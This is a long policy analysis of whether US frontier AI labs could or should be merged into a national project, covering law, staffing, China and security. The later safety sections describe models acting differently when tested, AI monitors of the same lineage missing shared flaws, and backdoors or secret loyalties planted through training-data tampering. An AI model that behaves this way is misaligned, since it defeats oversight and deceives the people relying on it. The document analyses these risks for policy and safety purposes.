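Some researchers would refuse to join on principle. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google did not renew the contract. Curi writes that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026, and that any deal between the companies, or with the government, would have to satisfy their top scientists. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition on "pacing the frontier".

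Much of this dissent concerns safety as well as the military. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other in February. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, later resigned over the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. People who would leave a merger intended to beat China might stay for one intended to let the labs slow down together. Employees don't always get their way, though, and OpenAI fired three in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

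A thought experiment by jhallard describes how departures could ruin a lab. In it, the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model that refuses military requests. The work takes twice as long as usual because employees stop making extra effort. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and managers spend their time reorganizing teams. Investors become nervous, and the government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats. Security clearance rules then divide the staff, customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

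The steps are plausible, but jhallard invented them. The story begins with a real dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and then labeled it a supply-chain risk. One step has already gone differently, because the dispute did not deter investors for long, as Anthropic's share sale in November showed. The government had not forced the company to retrain anything, so the later steps remain untested.

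The scenario also assumes that other American labs keep competing, so unhappy researchers and customers have somewhere to go. A merger of all five would remove most of those alternatives. Staff have the most leverage when another employer is ready to take them. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board gave way. Employees of a single national project could not make that threat unless they were willing to go abroad or leave frontier research.

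A whole frontier lab probably couldn't move abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a lab would need to move its chips, money and intellectual property. The president can tighten export controls and freeze foreign transactions without new legislation. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier lab would need to move millions. A company that abandoned its American assets would lose its computing power, its banks and most of its investors, and would probably fall behind.

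That argument does not show that individual researchers would stay. Redwood Research concedes that these measures probably would not stop people from leaving with their own money. Researchers can also leave a project without emigrating, by retiring, teaching or starting a different kind of company. Many of DeepMind's staff already live in London, and American rules on clearances and visas would not make them move.

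Redwood Research also thinks the expertise people carry in their heads would not be enough to compete with American labs. Anthropic's history is a partial counterexample, because a small group left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and by 2024 had built a model that rivaled OpenAI's best. But they did so in the United States, with American investors and rented American chips. If one project controlled most of the chips, people who left could slow it down badly without being able to build a competitor.

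### What automation would change

The staff's bargaining power depends on how much the labs need them, and AI is taking over more of their work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the people tested.

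According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. After reading this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), several of whom wrote AI 2027, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. A mass resignation would then no longer stop a lab's research.

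People still do the work that is hardest to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction depends on the same kind of judgment, and the most valuable tacit knowledge is probably about how to make that choice.

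Benchmarks may also overstate how much real work models can do alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If METR's doubling rate applied to internal work, a 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months, but Naam found that the task length in OpenAI's data had grown more slowly than such forecasts predicted.

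jhallard expects automation to move power from researchers to executives, whom governments know how to pressure. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under coercion, while one that depends on 15 executives and automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. A patient government might therefore get control later at a much lower cost. Some tacit knowledge could also become easier to transfer, if models trained on a lab's code and experiment records absorbed part of what its researchers know. Whoever copied the weights would then copy that know-how too.

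Automating AI research would also weaken one reason to merge. As a lab came to depend less on human researchers, it would gain less from adding another lab's staff, and a merger would become more a way to pool chips for automated research.

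## What legal powers could bring a merger about?

The frontier labs could merge by agreement if antitrust enforcers and judges let them. Forcing them to merge would be much harder, because no current statute clearly gives a president that power. People most often cite the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The president could use it to give one project first claim on the country's chips, but it does not provide for transferring companies to new owners or putting rivals under one management.

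### A merger by agreement

The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and wait, usually 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate. An agency that objects has to persuade a court to block the deal.

The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. If five labs had 20% each, the total would be 5 × 20² = 2,000. A merger of two would raise it to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800, and a merger of all five to 100² = 10,000, the highest possible figure. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30% of the market. The five labs could avoid that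 presumption only by showing that together they had no more than 30% of some wider market.

An administration that wanted the merger could decline to sue to block it. In 2006 the FTC concluded that United Launch Alliance, the rocket venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, would harm competition, but accepted it with conditions after the Pentagon argued that the benefits to national security outweighed the harm. State attorneys general, customers or rivals could still sue even if federal regulators approved the merger. Several states sued in 2019 to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint, continued the case after the Justice Department approved the deal, and lost in 2020. British and European regulators could also investigate, since the labs have many customers there.

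### The antitrust shield

The DPA can protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate at the government's request. Under section 708, officials can bring companies together to draft a "voluntary agreement" if the president finds a threat to national defense or preparedness. The attorney general must consult the FTC chairman and find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A company later sued under antitrust law can defend itself by showing that it was carrying out the approved agreement. Approval lasts five years, and the government can renew it.

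Past agreements have left the companies separate. Shipping companies have used them to plan how to supply the military with vessels in a war. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency made agreements with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies to coordinate information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). AI labs could use such agreements to share safety tests or computing power. They could also use them to pause training together, which might otherwise look like a cartel restricting output.

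A full merger fits section 708 badly. Lawyers could argue that combining the companies was a way to carry out an approved agreement, but the attorney general would have to explain why a joint venture or a shared data center would not be enough. Agreements also expire after five years unless renewed, so a permanently merged company could lose its protection if a later administration refused to renew. Even with that protection, the merger would still need the consent of the labs' directors and shareholders.

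### What a president could compel

The DPA's least controversial power is to put government orders ahead of everyone else's. The US-China commission wanted AI to get the top priority rating under this power. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes priority orders as routine in defense procurement, including for software. The government could use them to get Nvidia's chips before OpenAI does, or to get access to Claude before other customers. Priority orders could equip a new federal project quickly, and they would slow the labs' own training if chips were scarce, but they would not combine the labs.

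The president can also require a company to accept and perform a contract. The main uncertainty is whether this power extends beyond what the company already sells. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that some agencies think they can demand products a company doesn't ordinarily make. Baker thought Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and it hasn't. By default, Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply.

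If the government ordered Anthropic to provide Claude without its usual restrictions on use, officials could argue that they wanted the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the product. An order to retrain Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product. So would an order to give Claude's weights to OpenAI, since Anthropic doesn't sell them to anyone. The act also excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use these orders to keep researchers who refused to join a merged project.

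The broadest power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since. The act's definition of facilities covers most buildings and services related to their use, so data centers probably qualify. A president could try to order Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reserve most of their AI chips for one lab. To control the general civilian distribution of a material, he would first have to find that it was scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt the civilian market badly enough to cause real hardship.

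An allocation order is the closest match in current law to the forced transfer of compute in AI 2027. It could leave rival labs with too little compute for frontier training. But their shareholders would still own them, and their managers could decide what to do with the staff, weights and remaining machines.

The DPA also lets the government collect information. President Biden used this power to make AI companies report on their large training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights, in an order that Trump later rescinded. A government planning a merger could use the power to find out which lab had which chips. It would be much less useful for pooling the labs' methods, because the government must keep most of what it collects confidential. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, but the act also allows prison sentences of up to a year.

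| DPA power | Chips and data centers | Access to models | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | A national project could buy first | The government could move ahead of other customers | The government could reserve machines, but other labs could keep training |
| Compelled contracts | Cloud companies might have to accept the project as a customer | Labs might have to supply existing models, perhaps without usage limits | Authority to demand a new or retrained model is doubtful |
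| Allocation | The government could direct scarce capacity to one project | The government could set conditions on who gets a service | Rivals could lose the compute they need, but would remain separate companies |
| Information gathering | Officials could learn who has the machines | Officials could demand test results | Officials could demand reports, but could not freely share one lab's methods with another |

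Title II of the original Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment and condemn property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still gives the president a similar power. If a company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, the president may take over its plant and run it to fill the order. A president might try this against a lab, but a court could easily doubt that a general-purpose AI model fits a law about plants, mines and "articles or materials". If the attempt succeeded, the government would temporarily control one company's facilities.

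### Did Congress renew the Defense Production Act?

Congress has renewed the DPA, but only briefly. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it until January 2026, then extended it to September 30. A stopgap spending law moved the expiration date again, to December 11, according to a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The president signed that law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In early December, the powers to compel companies had only days left unless Congress acted again. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists Section 708 among the few provisions with no expiration date, so the antitrust shield would survive a lapse.

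The stopgap draft changed only the DPA's expiry date. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 but narrow its powers. The president could use priorities and allocations only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This is a weak limit, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. The bill would also stop the government from using the DPA to buy 15% or more of a company's equity. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August it had no Senate companion.

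Another change in the bill, a time limit, would matter more for a merger. The president could control the civilian distribution of a material for only one year, with an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A national project that depended on other companies' chips would probably need them for longer.

### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and that Truman had none. Congress had considered allowing seizures in labor disputes in 1947 and rejected the idea. Title II of the DPA was in force at the time,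 but the government's lawyers had called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. By that standard, Woodrow Wilson had a strong legal basis for taking over the railroads in 1917, because a 1916 law allowed it in wartime. A president who seized the AI labs by declaring an emergency would be in Truman's position, or possibly a worse one, because Congress has since let the requisition power lapse. Truman's seizure was also milder than a merger would be, because he left the steel companies' presidents in charge of their mills.

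A lawful seizure would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, and courts usually set it at market value. OpenAI's reported valuation in November, $1.25 trillion, is about ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled to today's economy. Compensation would probably cover model weights and training recipes as well as machines. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over a pesticide maker's data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. But the government can often take property first and argue about the price afterward, so the requirement might not delay a merger.

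The major questions doctrine is a more recent obstacle. Courts applying it expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch makes a decision of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein points out that the Supreme Court used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A forced merger of companies worth trillions of dollars would raise the same objection. The government could reply that Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents direct industry. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the doctrine does not belong in national security cases. Both arguments would support an order for chips better than an order to combine companies, which the act never mentions.

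Free speech law could limit orders about how a model behaves. If a lab's training choices are editorial decisions, requiring it to remove a model's safeguards could force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court gave some protection to the way social media companies select and rank posts, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. Moving chips between companies would raise this problem much less directly, but a merger that ended a lab's separate line of models might raise it again.

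### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

These powers came closest to being tested in 2026. The military had used special versions of Claude since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, according to the U.S.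 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation and did not carry out the DPA threat. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, pointed out at the time that the two measures contradicted each other. The designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while a DPA order would have treated it as essential.

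Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each version in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with Trump's ban and an order that barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond the statute. The government's justification rested entirely on a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, because the company could not directly see how the military used Claude or enforce its terms through the software.

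Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the government. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The law's definition of a supply-chain risk covers sabotage and other manipulation that could "deny" or "disrupt" a system's operation. The majority did not require bad intent, so a company could be a risk for openly enforcing limits in its contract. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had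 meant to stop deliberate and deceptive subversion, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet done so, and at the start of December Anthropic was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the second law. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

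The dispute shows that the government can hurt a lab badly without owning it or having clear authority to direct its work. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Other labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth's ultimatum, so their agreement doesn't show that the threat worked. Anthropic kept refusing after the punishment began, and it sold shares to the public in November.

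None of this establishes a power to merge labs. Hegseth never issued a DPA order, so no court decided whether the act covers a lab's weights or training. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Blacklisting also separates a lab from the government, which is the opposite of merging. Officials could threaten to blacklist a lab that refused to merge, but the September ruling would give them little support because it concerned limits on how the military could use a product.

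The judges' deference may matter more in a future case. In April, the same appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. A court that reasoned this way might let a president's allocation of chips stand during a war, at least while the companies challenged it, and the favored lab might finish its training run before they won.

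### What only Congress could do

Congress could order the labs to transfer their weights and machines to one project, forbid private frontier training, exempt the project from antitrust law and pay the owners. It has combined competitors by statute before. After Penn Central and several other northeastern railroads went bankrupt, Congress passed a law in 1973 that moved much of their property into a new company, Conrail, which began operating in 1976. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, partly because the owners could sue the government if they received too little. Unlike those failing railroads, the frontier labs have investors who expect enormous profits, which limits the comparison.

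The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the clearest precedent for a lawful state monopoly on a technology. The Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories passed to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, on January 1, 1947. The president appointed its five members, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw their work. The act made the government the only owner of fissionable material, such as plutonium, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It banned patents on atomic weapons and required compensation for patents it canceled. It also restricted the sharing of information about weapons and fissionable material, with penalties up to death for disclosures intended to harm the United States.

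The act made an exception for research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. An AI law could make a similar exception for private training runs below a FLOP limit. Congress or a regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms let labs train more capable models with the same compute.

Companies continued to run many of the plants under government contract during the nuclear monopoly. Congress ended the monopoly in stages, letting private companies own reactors under license in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964.

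In 1946, however, the government already owned nearly everything the act reserved for it. It had few private owners to compensate and no popular products to withdraw. An AI monopoly would take technology from companies that investors value in the trillions of dollars, and Congress would have to decide whether the hundreds of millions of people who use the companies' models could keep using them.

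## Would one project be safer than several?

Safety would be one of the main reasons to ask Congress for a merger. Competing labs have a reason to hurry, and rushing as they approach superintelligence could lead to loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. A merger would end the rivalry between the labs, but it would also affect how China behaves, how easily spies could steal model weights, and how many separately trained models the country has.

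### Racing between American labs

A lab that wants to stay ahead can pause only for as long as its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose OpenAI is one month ahead of Anthropic and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. OpenAI can stop to fix a safety problem for only a month before it loses first place, but a project that merged all the American labs could stop for seven months before a Chinese lab caught up. Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought, think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the technology first threatens humanity's survival.

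A merger would probably reduce racing among American labs, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, as Google Brain and DeepMind did for years under one owner. Competition can also make labs more careful. A lab gains by exposing a rival's dangerous model, by publishing safety research that makes it look responsible, and by selling a safer product if customers can tell the difference. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behavior and published the results. A single project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to test its models.

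Such pressure works best on faults that outsiders can see. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, but they can't easily tell if it behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior. Competition therefore does least to fix the faults most likely to lead to loss of control.

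Regulation might achieve much of what a merger would. If every lab had to pass the same tests before it trained a much more capable model, a careful lab would fall less far behind a careless one. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body could approve such training runs. They concede that good regulation is hard, and that without a merger it may do little to slow the race. The record so far supports them. The labs' September 2026 accord with Trump is voluntary, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would create a regulator. But a Congress that can't agree on mandatory tests is even less likely to agree on merging companies worth trillions of dollars, so it makes little sense to compare an ideal merger with today's regulation.

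A merger would help most if the government wanted to stop AGI development altogether. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, acknowledge that a halt might be easier to arrange with fewer developers. They add that if a project's leaders found its strategy too dangerous, the project could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Those leaders would have to be willing to switch, though, after the government had hired them to win a race.

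### A larger lead over China

A merger would end the rivalry at home and might also lengthen the American lead, which would allow a longer pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing later. Pooling the five labs' compute would give the project a one-time gain of about 11 months over OpenAI alone, if compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

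Several things could erase that gain. The project would probably be more bureaucratic than the labs and might produce fewer new ideas. China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the US project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The lead also has to be used for safety. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a project founded to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead. The September 2026 argument over a voluntary slowdown suggests they are right. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes opponents of the slowdown as fearing its effect on competition with China. A government project founded to beat China would face the same objection, and opponents of a pause could cite its founding documents.

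### Could a national project provoke an attack?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing believe, then racing is self-defeating. If governments understand what superintelligence can do, China will see an American project as a threat to its survival. The United States gains no lead if Chinese spies can steal the project's work, and if they can't, China has a reason to attack before the project finishes.

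Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The first is that China doesn't understand what superintelligence means, in which case the United States would have no reason to race it. The second is that the United States hides its progress, which would be very hard with a project of this size. The third is that China expects a good chance of winning the race, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for caution.

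The dilemma is less clear-cut in practice because spying can partly succeed. China might learn enough to stay a few months behind, which would leave the Americans some time for safety work without making Beijing desperate. Governments also tolerate threats that, in theory, a rational state would attack. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, when China could not have struck back with nuclear weapons, but let it continue.

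Katzke and Futerman also dispute the idea that a race is inevitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. They think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In their illustration, both countries get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

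If China holds back with probability *p*, then under these payoffs holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold depends heavily on the 2 points the United States gets if it races alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

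Katzke and Futerman assign a low payoff to winning the race because they think the winner would still face war, loss of control and a threat to its own democracy. Aschenbrenner would assign a much higher one. Game theory can't settle how dangerous winning would be.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it races. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% to change that decision. They think inspectors could verify such an agreement, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference is doubtful while companies train frontier models in the same data centers that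 serve their customers. A merger might make inspection easier because inspectors would have only one American organization to watch.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

China could also interfere without starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states will sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country control over the rest. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

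The paper describes an escalating series of attacks. A state would begin with espionage. It could then use insiders or hackers to tamper with training data or weights so that the finished model performed badly. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help conceal the tampering. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

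*Superintelligence Strategy* harshly criticizes the US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. It describes a desert compound that satellites could easily see and an enemy could destroy, staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. It says that building the data centers underground would take three to five times as long and would still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

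Their alternative is for states to stay vulnerable to each other. They would like governments to agree not to fortify large data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. This conflicts with the case for a well-guarded national project, because fortifications that kept Chinese spies from the weights would also take away China's confidence that it could stop the project if it had to.

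Whether China would attack is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over seemingly harmless activity in another, and they think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power during the Cuban missile crisis. A state would be most likely to take that risk if it saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion. Covert sabotage seems much more plausible than a missile strike, since states have already done it. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war.

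Most of these dangers also apply to private labs. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) agree that the United States couldn't hide a national project and that China would speed up its own AI work and try to disrupt the project. But they think sabotage is just as likely if private companies do the work. They also doubt that China could push much harder than it already is, citing a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure (about $275 billion after adjusting for China's lower prices).

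That sum is less than half of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so China may have plenty of room to accelerate, although it might not be able to get the chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which is consistent with Luong and Chan's findings. If they are right, a declared American project meant to beat China could prompt China to start racing. Beijing does react to American policy. In September 2026 it warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

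Merging the labs would make sabotage more effective. If an attacker disabled one of today's labs, the other four would carry on. A merged project could spread its work over distant sites, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between the sites would be too vulnerable, even if they ran over dedicated cables.

Including allies might make a project less threatening. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares private projects, a national project, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. He ranks the national project first for security and last for peacefulness, and the allied partnership first for peacefulness and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and they favor the partnership he proposes. But an alliance that included Taiwan could look more threatening to Beijing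 than an American project would.

### Would one project be harder to rob?

With five labs, a thief can choose the one with the weakest defenses. If each lab independently has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A single project with the same defenses as each lab would have a 20% chance. A merger would therefore raise the risk of theft only if the single project's chance were above 67%, more than three times that of each lab.

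But if the government protected five separate labs well enough to cut each one's risk to 5%, the chance of at least one theft would be 23%, nearly as low as for the single project. Better protection can therefore reduce the risk of theft about as much as a merger. The comparison also leaves out that a thief who robs a merged project may get all of the country's frontier AI work rather than one company's.

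Hadshar and Davidson expect one project to be better protected, because it would be richer and closer to the government. They also expect it to attract more serious attacks sooner, leaving less time to build defenses. Merging the labs' existing staff would not give spies more people to approach, but a crash program would probably hire many more. They think a merger is more likely to keep the model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

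The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. A lab at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while a lab at the fifth could withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to Belfield, no company met even the third level in September 2024. The measures Harris and Harris list for the fifth level include storing the weights on a completely isolated network, formally verifying key hardware, and adding electronic noise so that spies can't infer secrets from a machine's emissions. A former Israeli cyber operative told them that this would be "really hard". Many of these measures would also slow research down.

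Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year on their study and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, data center executives and former special forces operators. In November 2024 they toured an AI data center with some of the former operators. One operator said an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead estimated that repairs to the $2 billion facility would then take at least six months. Fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

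A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that two security flaws, which together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, went unaddressed for months. Researchers also told them that some discoveries could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such a discovery to another in ten minutes. Guarding the weights would not stop that kind of leak. A merger could make it worse, because one spy could learn the secrets of five labs. The project could restrict each team to what it needed to know, as the Manhattan Project did, but it would then lose some of the benefit of pooling methods.

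The Harrises conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Outsiders cannot easily check this because most of the Harrises' sources are anonymous and they blacked out many passages. They advise assuming that China knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its leading companies, but they admit they have no specific information about which companies. Their interviews are good evidence that a capable state could steal from the labs, but much weaker evidence of how much China has taken.

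The Harrises also found that security against theft depends on security against sabotage. If an attacker disabled a project's best-protected data center, the project would have to stop or move its work to a less secure one, where the weights would be easier to steal. Five labs have the same problem, but it would be acute for a project that relied on one secure site.

The labs were still insecure in 2026. In July, the startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Harjas argues that the United States should not let its labs build more capable models until they can withstand a state's hackers. The government could impose that condition on five separate labs as well as on a single national project.

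Chinese companies can also learn from American models without stealing their weights. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), six Chinese companies have sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and trained their own models on the answers. The agencies consider this the core of those companies' strategy. A company that already had the weights would have little need to do this, so the campaigns are weak evidence that stolen weights have not spread widely in China. If a merged project sold its model to the public, that model could be copied in the same way. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but then no one outside the project could use it.

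### How many lineages?

A full merger would probably leave the country with one lineage, a family of models descended from the same training runs, so a hidden flaw in a base model would matter more. Such flaws are hard to find because reinforcement learning rewards what a model does and reveals little about why. Rendall and colleagues explain that many different goals can lead to the same behavior in training, and the difference might appear only when people use the model for something new.

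Labs increasingly use AI to check AI, by having models review code or watch other models for signs of deception. A checker from the same lineage may have the same flaw as the model it checks, and so fail to catch it. If the flawed model also helped to train its successor, it might pass the flaw on.

An enemy could deliberately plant a flaw in a single project's models. A former Israeli operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American "AI superweapon" with a Chinese or Russian backdoor in its weights, which an attacker might insert by tampering with the training data. If there were several separately developed models, the attacker would have to compromise each one to control them all. Hadshar and Davidson think insiders could also make a project's models secretly loyal to a few people, and that this would be easier in a single project because fewer outside experts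 could discover it.

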